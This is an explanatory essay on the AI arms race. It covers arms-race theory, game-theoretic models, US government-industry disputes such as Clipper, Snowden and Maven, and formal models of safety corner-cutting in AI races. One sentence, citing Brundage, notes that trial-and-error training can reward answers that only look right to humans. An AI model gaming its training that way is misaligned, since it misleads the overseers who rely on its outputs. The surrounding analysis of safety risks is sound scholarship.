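# AI as an arms race: how competition between states and developers affects safety, and why governments and companies find it hard to work together

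## What an arms race is, and how AI departs from the pattern

An "AI arms race" is the common name for the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first. The competitors include states, above all the United States and China, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of these companies are also American or Chinese. According to McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, leaders who speak of an arms race reason that a power that falls behind in AI will soon be a lesser power.

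People fear that an AI arms race could weaken AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. This work takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind has little to spare. Racing means giving up some safety or caution to reach a capability before a rival. Whether competition has that effect, and why governments and companies have not cooperated to prevent it, depends partly on what kind of race this is. The theory of arms races was developed around ships, soldiers and warheads that governments ordered and owned, and only some of it applies to AI.

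### Quantity and quality

People have spoken of arms races since the 1850s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*. The term means a contest in which rivals build up military power mainly in response to each other. A build-up driven by other motives is not an arms race. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, gave the example of the US Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power. A country can also arm to keep its factories busy.

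Huntington, an American political scientist, sorted arms races by how the rivals grow stronger. In a race of quantity, they add more of what they already have, as France and Germany did with soldiers between 1871 and 1914. In a race of quality, they replace their weapons with better ones. He likened a race of quantity to a marathon and a race of quality to a series of "hundred yard dashes", each from a fresh starting line.

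The naval contest between Britain and France shows how a new technology can make an existing lead less important. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, so Britain's lead in sail mattered little. Britain outbuilt France in steam, but France had meanwhile turned to ironclads. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction, compared with Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen.

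Huntington concluded that innovation brings rivals closer to parity, because separate laboratories working on the same problem usually reach the same answer at about the same time. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and its first hydrogen bomb ten months after the American one. He also thought that races of quality end in war less often than races of quantity, because they burden the population less and leave neither side far behind. This second claim is plausible but uncertain, because it rests on only thirteen races, several of which mixed the two kinds.

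Competition in AI is mostly about quality, but it depends on a race for quantity in chips and data centres. By Huntington's logic, leads should be short. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate essays on such questions, written for the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, do expect rough parity between the United States and China. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with Western ones despite American export controls.

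Competitors in AI may not start each new round of the race level, as they did in the older pattern. Unlike an ironclad warship, AI can help build its successor, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at the AI company OpenAI, expects that help to speed up innovation. If the leader gets most of the benefit, it will start the next round ahead.

### The security dilemma

Fear alone can start an arms race, even when neither side wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how this happens. A security dilemma is a situation in which what one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a navy can protect one state and threaten another. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that could do this could also raid a rival's coast and cut off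 its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw it as a means of conquering Britain. Jervis thought the British were right about the German fleet but often forgot how threatening their own looked to Germany.

No authority above the two states could enforce a promise between them, and a government that means well today cannot bind its successor. The dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when outsiders can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one.

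### Richardson's equations

After the First World War, as *Arms Race* recounts, politicians and the public could find no political logic that accounted for the slaughter, and they seized on the idea that arms competition had a momentum of its own. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had served in an ambulance unit during the war, put that momentum into two equations. Write x and y for the arms of the two sides:

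dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = mx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one state's arms grow. This rate rises with the rival's arms, and k and m measure how strongly. It falls as the state's own arms increase, because of their cost and burden, and a and b measure the size of this effect. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievances that would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

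The build-up levels off if the product of the two restraints, ab, is greater than the product of the two reactions, km. If ab is smaller, the build-up grows without limit or, where both sides start with few arms and much goodwill, reverses into disarmament. For example, if restraint is 0.4 and reaction 0.5 on both sides, ab is 0.16 and km is 0.25, so the build-up does not level off. If each side starts with 100 units and grievances are ignored, each adds 50 in response to its rival and cuts 40 because of the burden, ending the first period with 110. Each adds 11 in the next period, about 12 in the one after that, and so on without limit.

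If the two numbers are swapped, ab is 0.25 and km is 0.16, and the race stops. Two sides with a constant grievance of 10 each settle at 100 units each, where reaction adds 40, grievance adds 10 and burden subtracts 50.

Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also assume that each side knows what the other has. But in 1914, Huntington reports, the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army was larger than theirs by 134,000.

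### Two games

Theorists use games to model people who do stop to think. In a simple game, two rivals each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. These are the payoffs to one player, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| The player's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (stag hunt) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

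The type of game depends on what a player gets by racing while its rival is careful. If it gets 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they wait for the stag, but who lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Nobody gains by racing against a careful rival, because being careful too would bring 4. But a player may still race for fear that its rival will. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, care brings 4p on average, since a careful player gets 0 against a racer. Racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, since each player gets 2 if both race. Care is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. A player who puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, even though both players would prefer that neither did.

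If the lone racer gets 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one. Racing is the better choice either way, so reassurance doesn't help, and two sensible players end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. To get them to cooperate, someone has to change the payoffs, or the players have to expect to play repeatedly, which, as Jervis notes, can make cooperation worthwhile. People who picture AGI as a finish line are in effect assuming that the game is played only once.

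Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited contributes most to the security dilemma. In the stag hunt, this is the fear of being the only careful player, who gets 0. If that payoff rises to 1, a player needs to be only 1/2 confident, rather than 2/3, that the other will be careful before being careful makes sense. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Any argument about racing therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second in AI.

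### What is different about AI

Private companies build AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons, beginning with the American wartime Manhattan Project, and still tightly control them. McNamara observes that the US government has less control over AI companies, and that its armed forces now rely on civilian innovation where they once led it. Private firms also did most weapons development before the First World War, according to Huntington, and sold to any state that was interested. But their customers were states, while a frontier AI developer sells to businesses and the public and sets its own timetable. Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, worries that a company's misstep could set off an escalation that no government chose.

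The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that competition between companies is a misleading model for competition between countries. Companies competing for market share gain largely at each other's expense, but countries can all grow richer from the same technology. This is a fair objection to much of the arms-race rhetoric. It is a weaker answer to the security dilemma, because the same AI model may give a neighbouring country both economic and military gains.

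AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, meaning useful for civilian and military purposes, but AI is much more so. Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear work occupies a narrow niche, and that international inspectors can go through a power station and learn little about the country's conventional forces. To find out what an AI model is for, inspectors would probably need the algorithms, the training data and the details of its use, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. Limiting AI could also mean giving up new medical treatments and cleaner energy, whereas limiting warheads sacrifices no such civilian benefits.

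The blurring of the line between military and civilian technology is partly a matter of choice. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos because the military wanted them to survive an attack, while the space rockets stood above ground and used liquid fuel because the space agencies wanted to carry more payload. Vaynman and Volpe would like the leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable in a similar way, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

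AI capability is also hard to measure. Kreps writes that analysts could count missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. This uncertainty makes AI resemble the early nuclear age more than the later years of treaties and inspections. Kreps describes the Americans and the Soviets as deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Huntington records that in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force an extra $900 million, partly because of reports about Soviet aircraft production that later looked exaggerated.

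Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, could start with hardware. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, and if a few suppliers keep making the most advanced chips, inspectors could trace them and ask each owner to account for their use. This would measure computing effort, which is not the same as capability, and Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether a computer is doing civilian or military work.

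Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. McNamara notes that AI may be fairly easy to replicate or adapt even if it was very expensive to develop. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run. Others may have their models stolen, and Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from doing so. The thief would still need computing power, so a lead in chips may outlast a lead in models. But a careful developer cannot be sure that only careful people will use its models.

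Finally, AI may be a shared hazard, a danger that one developer creates for itself, its rivals and the public. Nuclear arsenals carry some of this danger, through accidents and false alarms, but a warhead threatens its owner mostly because the enemy may retaliate. With AI, the worry is that the system itself will cause harm. Brundage gives three reasons for this worry. The training data are too vast for people to check, researchers struggle to understand what happens inside the systems, and training by trial and error can reward an answer that merely looks right to a human. Experts disagree about how large the danger is. McNamara reported in January 2024 that some saw little hard evidence for the most extreme fears.

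That dispute affects which of the games above applies. Take the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone racer gets 5, and suppose racing carries some chance of an accident that leaves the racer with nothing. At a 10 per cent chance, lone racing is worth 4.5 on average, still more than the 4 from mutual care. At 30 per cent it is worth 3.5, less than mutual care, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two governments with different estimates of the risk may therefore believe they are in different games.

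### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for motives. Rivals who distrust each other can still share an interest in not being destroyed, and that shared interest allowed Cold War governments to reach agreements. McNamara would borrow graduated reciprocation from that period, in which one side makes a small concession and waits for the other to match it, as well as the moral taboo that developed around nuclear weapons. He hopes that AI experts will press for safeguards as nuclear scientists did, but warns that they are closer to commercial interests than scientists on government programmes were. The comparison fails for how the treaties worked, because they relied on governments owning the weapons and on inspectors being able to recognise and count them.

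James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, objects to the common claim that AI will change war as much as the bomb did. He doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. A state that can destroy a few of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. Such a state can disconnect its command systems from outside networks if AI threatens to break into them, and smuggle bombs in by other routes if AI perfects missile defence. A surprise attack on all of a rival's warheads would also have to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal.

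If Fearon is right, the first state to reach AGI gains less than the racers suppose, so a state also has less to gain by racing alone. But his argument is about AI's actual capabilities, and governments act on their beliefs about them. Karl Mueller stresses this difference in the same collection, arguing that a leader who fears a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may attack early, even if no such strike is technically possible.

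## Governments and technology companies before the AI race, 1940 to 2018

The US government lacked both the scientific and the engineering expertise to build an atomic bomb by itself, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). The Army Corps of Engineers managed the work, universities supplied the scientists, and companies built and ran the plants. The government still directed everything because it paid for the work, owned the results and was the only customer. By 2018, companies were paying for most of the advanced work in computing, and three disputes had given them and their staff reasons to avoid close ties with the government.

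### The Manhattan Project's contracts

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce its plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company hesitated because nuclear chain reactions were far outside its experience, it was already short of technical staff, and its engineers thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely. Its leaders also feared being called a "merchant of death" again, as critics had called DuPont after it supplied 40 per cent of the Allies' smokeless powder in the First World War.

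DuPont took the job in December 1942, and the government agreed to pay its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. The government received all patents from the work and in return covered the company against losses and liabilities. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, which suited Groves because he would not have to coordinate a company with a university laboratory.

At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the government similarly owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the University of California provided the managers and employees, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. *Patenting the bomb* describes how the government also tried secretly to acquire a monopoly on patents for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

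By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. Secrecy made the spending easier. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Groves could ignore most peacetime politics as long as the White House backed him. Workers learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves at first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they needed to talk freely with one another.

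Information about the Manhattan Project leaked despite the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other disclosures. In one case, agents traced sermons by Southern clergymen about the energy in uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The official history attributes what secrecy there was more to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to the threat of prosecution. A new Manhattan Project for AI would need a peacetime substitute for those motives.

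The project was also a race against Germany, and government control did not prevent shortcuts. To save time, the planners skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build before a full-sized factory. Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory, decided to build the first experimental reactor at a sports ground in the city without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists needed several days to satisfy themselves that the reactor posed little danger, and it did work safely.

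Even in the 1940s, a company could refuse the government once officials could no longer appeal to the war. DuPont asked to leave the plutonium works at Hanford as soon as the war was over. It had promised to run the works until the end of October 1946, and it politely turned down a plea from the secretary of war to stay longer. It came back in 1950 to build new reactors at Savannah River, but only after asking for full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security.

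Congress kept the wartime model when it created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. In a 1951 report, the Commission compared its relationship with its contractors to a company's relationship with its branch offices. The contractor ran the plant, and the Commission expected it to use its own initiative. The Commission set the objectives, had full access to information about the work, and could step in wherever it thought necessary.

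### Guaranteed purchases

In electronics, the government relied more on buying than on owning, as Mowery (2011) describes in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 without direct Pentagon funding, and its managers worried that the military would classify the invention and cut off the civilian market. They demonstrated it privately to officers in June 1948, partly to find out whether this would happen, and the officers did not demand classification. The armed services later helped spread the technology, and paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951 conference about it.

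Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, in 1958. The military paid for little of that research, but the company knew the military would buy large numbers of a chip that met its needs. Mowery likens the prospect of those orders to a prize. Robert Noyce, a manager at the rival chip maker Fairchild, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending.

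The early chips cost too much for most civilian uses. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the guidance computers for the Apollo moon programme used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile programme had become the largest buyer. These orders mattered because each doubling of the total number of chips produced cut costs by 20 to 30 per cent, as manufacturers gained experience. At 25 per cent per doubling, a sixteenfold increase in total production cuts the cost of a chip to about a third.

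As chips became cheaper, civilian buyers soon outnumbered military ones. Governments bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962 but only 10 per cent in 1978, by which time the industry the Pentagon had created no longer depended on it.

The Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme around 1980 because the electronics in its weapons were falling behind commercial electronics. Officials wanted to share the technology among defence contractors and to limit civilian use of the new chips, because they feared the Soviet Union would copy them. But the companies in the programme had invested about $300 million of their own money, and they hoped to sell to the much larger civilian market while keeping their methods from competitors. Intel refused to take part and developed its own advanced chips.

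### Who pays for research

The same shift occurred across American research and development (R&D). The federal share of funding peaked at 67 per cent in 1964 and had fallen to 18 per cent by 2022, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates the share at about 19 per cent for 2024.

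| | 1964 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of US R&D funding | 67% | 19% |
| Business share of US R&D funding | 31% | 75% |
| Federal R&D funding, in 2017 dollars | $78 billion | $148 billion |
| Federal R&D funding as a share of GDP | 1.86% | 0.63% |
| Part of federal R&D money spent in company laboratories | 57% | 19% |

After inflation, the government's R&D funding nearly doubled over those sixty years, while business funding grew about sixteenfold. The comparison is not exact because some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D in the 2023 survey, but that change would make the growth in business funding look smaller.

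The last row of the table is the most informative about talent. NCSES reports that companies carried out $45 billion of federally funded R&D in 1964 and $28 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars. If companies spent nearly all of their own research money in their own laboratories, the federal government paid for about 55 per cent of the work in those laboratories in 1964 and about 5 per cent in 2024. Engineers in American companies were quite likely to be working on government problems in 1964, but hardly any were by 2024.

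AI researchers also moved into industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to nearly 70 per cent in 2020. Companies could offer them higher pay and far more computing power than universities or government laboratories.

The government's share of funding is larger for research alone, excluding the development work that turns results into products. NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* puts the federal share of research funding at 34 per cent, down from a peak of 63 per cent in the mid-1960s. But most of the cost of a frontier AI model comes from building it at scale, and companies pay for that.

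The shift in funding also gave companies more bargaining power. A company that earns nearly all its money from other customers can turn down a government contract, and it has to consider how those customers, many of them abroad, will view its dealings with Washington. Its most valuable employees can also find another job within days. All of these pressures appeared in the three disputes that followed.

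### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a telephone device that encrypted calls so that only someone with the right key could listen. The FBI feared that the device would make its wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative, the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the chip to give callers strong encryption while letting the government keep a spare key.

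Every chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Each call carried a short block of data containing the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, combine them, decrypt the call's key and listen. AT&T agreed to use the chip.

Most of the industry objected. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy equipment that the US government could unlock, and they already resented export rules that treated strong encryption as a munition. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would abuse the stored keys. Cryptographers complained that they could not check the encryption method properly because the NSA had kept it secret.

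In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a flaw in how the chip checked that the data block was genuine. The check used a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took less than an hour on average in his tests. The call would still be encrypted, but police would find nothing useful in the block.

The administration had made Clipper a voluntary government standard, but almost nobody outside the government bought the chip, and it was defunct by 1996. Officials tried other schemes for storing keys, without much success, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption. The companies won largely because the government needed them to adopt the chip and had no good way to make them do it.

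### The Snowden disclosures, 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme that collected the communications of foreign targets from nine American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. Much of the world's email passed through these companies, and a 2008 law let the government compel them to help.

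The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they handed over data only when the law required it. At least one of them, Yahoo, had fought an earlier order before a secret court. It gave way in 2008 after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

The relationship got worse in October 2013, when the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, without serving the companies a legal order. The companies had been defending their cooperation with the government as limited and lawful, and had not known about the tapping.

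Technology executives worried most about losing foreign customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. This was an early projection, but it gives an idea of what executives were hearing at the time.

Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centres. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's device for the police. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and 2024.

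In 2016, the FBI went to court to make Apple write software that would help it open an iPhone used by a gunman who had died in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, saying the software would put all its customers at risk. The FBI dropped the case after someone else found a way to open the phone, so no court settled whether the government could compel a company to weaken its own product.

### Project Maven, 2017 to 2018

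American drones were recording far more video than military analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to pick out objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people. Google supplied AI tools and some help in using them. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and that the work was not for offensive uses.

The contract became widely known in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They feared that the software would help choose targets for drone strikes, even if it was first used for something else, and that people would stop trusting Google with their data. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen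 employees resigned.

Google's managers told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, which was less than 0.01 per cent of the roughly $111 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2017. Losing a few leading researchers could easily have cost more. On 1 June 2018 Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not design AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It could still do many other kinds of military work, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. That October Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of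 the necessary security certifications.

The rule on weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google removed its whole list of prohibited uses. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves much more to its own judgement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, attributed the change partly to global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

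The protest ended Google's role in Maven and changed the company's policies for a while, but the project continued with other contractors. One was the data analysis company Palantir, which won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of Maven in 2024.

### What the companies went on selling

Large government contracts suggest that Silicon Valley and Washington can work together, although people often cite these episodes to explain why they cannot. The Central Intelligence Agency chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth about $600 million in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures, and Amazon fought in court to keep it. Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in 2019, although the Pentagon cancelled it after a long legal fight with Amazon. When some Microsoft employees protested in 2019 against supplying headsets to the Army, the company refused to withdraw, and in 2021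 it won a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion.

Smaller deals drew less attention. In 2020 Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher and critic of the industry, searched public records for subcontracts with the Pentagon and federal law enforcement since 2016. He counted more than 5,000 involving Microsoft, more than 350 involving Amazon and more than 250 involving Google. A subcontract can cover just a few software licences, so the totals are a poor guide to the value of the work, but they suggest that the companies were not refusing it.

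Google also soon returned to military work. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Google's rule against weapons was still in force, but it did not prevent the company from taking large military contracts. In 2025 Google was among the companies that signed military AI contracts.

Companies therefore did not stop cooperating with the government, but they and their staff resisted some kinds of cooperation. In the Clipper and Snowden disputes, companies resisted government access to their products and their customers' data. Google's staff resisted a particular use of their work. Companies still sold the government ordinary computing services. Cooperation on AI safety, though, often means giving officials access to unreleased models and to information about their weaknesses, which is closer to what companies fought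 over in 1993 and 2013 than to renting out servers.

Even the narrower claim is hard to prove, because companies had a commercial reason to resist in both cases. Foreign customers would have disliked a telephone with a Clipper chip or a tapped data centre, whatever executives felt about Washington. A company with no past conflict with the government might still refuse to show its most valuable product to a government that leaks, regulates and buys from its competitors. The lasting effects are easier to find in engineering than in attitudes. After 2013, companies built encryption that they could not undo themselves, and this was an obstacle for officials who wanted access, however well the two sides got on.

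## The first models of an AI race and the first objections to the phrase, 2013 to 2022

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in October 2013 by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, presented one of the first mathematical models of a race to build AI. It assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful and might cause a disaster if its builders skimped on precautions, then worked out how much safety a team would give up to finish first. Later researchers changed some of these assumptions and in places got the opposite answer. Critics objected to calling the competition an arms race, partly because they thought the phrase could help to start one.

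### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team can therefore give up a little safety or a lot, whereas the prisoner's dilemma only lets it choose between care and racing. Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the outcome depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

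A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team, the laggard, can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − e. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

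s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing the race, which is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.2 gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the laggard gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, by standing aside. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, which would not increase its payoff. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard would get 0.3 by standing aside and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

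The leader always wins this race, and the leader causes any disaster. The laggard builds nothing, but the threat that it might makes the leader cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, as each reduces its safety a little in response to the other. They propose lowering the danger by building trust between teams, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors.

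The formula also implies that if two teams are exactly level, the gap is 0, so safety is 0 and disaster is certain, however slight the enmity between them. No real developer would behave like that, but the model's teams do because even the smallest advantage decides who wins.

### What the teams know about each other

Rivals often don't know how capable the other side is. To compare different states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by cutting safety. That gains little if µ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a less capable team can easily win by taking more risk.

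If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the gap, as before. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

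| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both races are safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the first race, each thing they learn adds to the danger. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team stays careful, and a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When they know both capabilities, two strong teams will also skimp on safety if their capabilities are close. As µ grows, close contests become rarer, but contests between two weak teams become even rarer.

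The second race is safer when each rival knows both capabilities than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a case in which people would be "better off not knowing", but their formulas only partly support this. In the model, ignorance of one's own capability always improves safety, while secrecy between rivals does so only when capability or enmity is high enough.

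Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. In the first race, if teams know one another's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead assumes that a team's chance of winning rises with its lead. How steeply it rises depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 99 per cent if it is 50. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model's answer approaches that of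 the older model, the gap divided by enmity.

When luck plays a larger part, a team gains little by cutting safety, so even close rivals are more careful. Rivals who learn that they are far apart still compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is nearly enough to decide who wins. A government deciding whether to reveal its progress in AI would therefore need to know how much AI research still depends on luck, which is hard to measure.

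They illustrate the effect of secrecy with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without showing the missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4, but they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa, however, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

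These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and each has other possible explanations. The danger in the missile race also came mainly from the build-up itself, whereas the model is about accidents caused by neglecting safety. The atomic bomb is a closer match. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

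### Gaps between states, and safety advances that backfire

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when both sides' capabilities are known, a wider gap between them never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper about rival states, found that a wider gap sometimes does. In their model, each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. In each period it can also choose to wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

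A state that is behind has two reasons to wait before deploying the technology. It may learn to deploy it more safely, and its current version may be too primitive to win. If enmity is moderate or the older technology works badly, the state waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

If enmity is high and the older technology has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard gambles on it. Catching up would make the laggard less dangerous, because it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind but still in contention and can win only by taking a shortcut. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. People in a later laboratory game also tended to take more risks when they were behind (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026,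 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

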